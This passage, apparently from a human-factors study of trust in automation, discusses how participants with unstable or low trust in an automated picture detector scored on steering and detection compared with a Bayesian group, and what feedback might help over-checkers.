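Steadier trust does not always lead to better decisions. In Chung and Yang's experiment, the oscillators, whose trust ratings swung widely, had practically the same total score as the Bayesian group. This is probably because they relied on the detector about as much, following it without checking on 40% of trials, compared with 42% in the Bayesian group. The comparison is rough because there were only 14 oscillators, but it suggests that an intervention could make people's ratings much steadier without changing what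 they do.

The disbelievers lost points by checking the pictures on 78% of trials, which took them away from the steering. They scored 133 points lower than the Bayesian group on steering and only 14 points higher on detection, and the detection difference could easily be chance. Steering was worth up to ten points per trial and detection up to five, so the extra checking wasn't worthwhile. The same behaviour might have been right in a task where missing a threat was disastrous.

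The disbelievers also reported more confidence in their own performance than the Bayesian group did, which fits Lee and Moray's account of operators who compare the machine with themselves. Showing such people a more accurate figure for the detector would help with only half of that comparison. They would also need to know how well they do without it and how many steering points they lose with each check.
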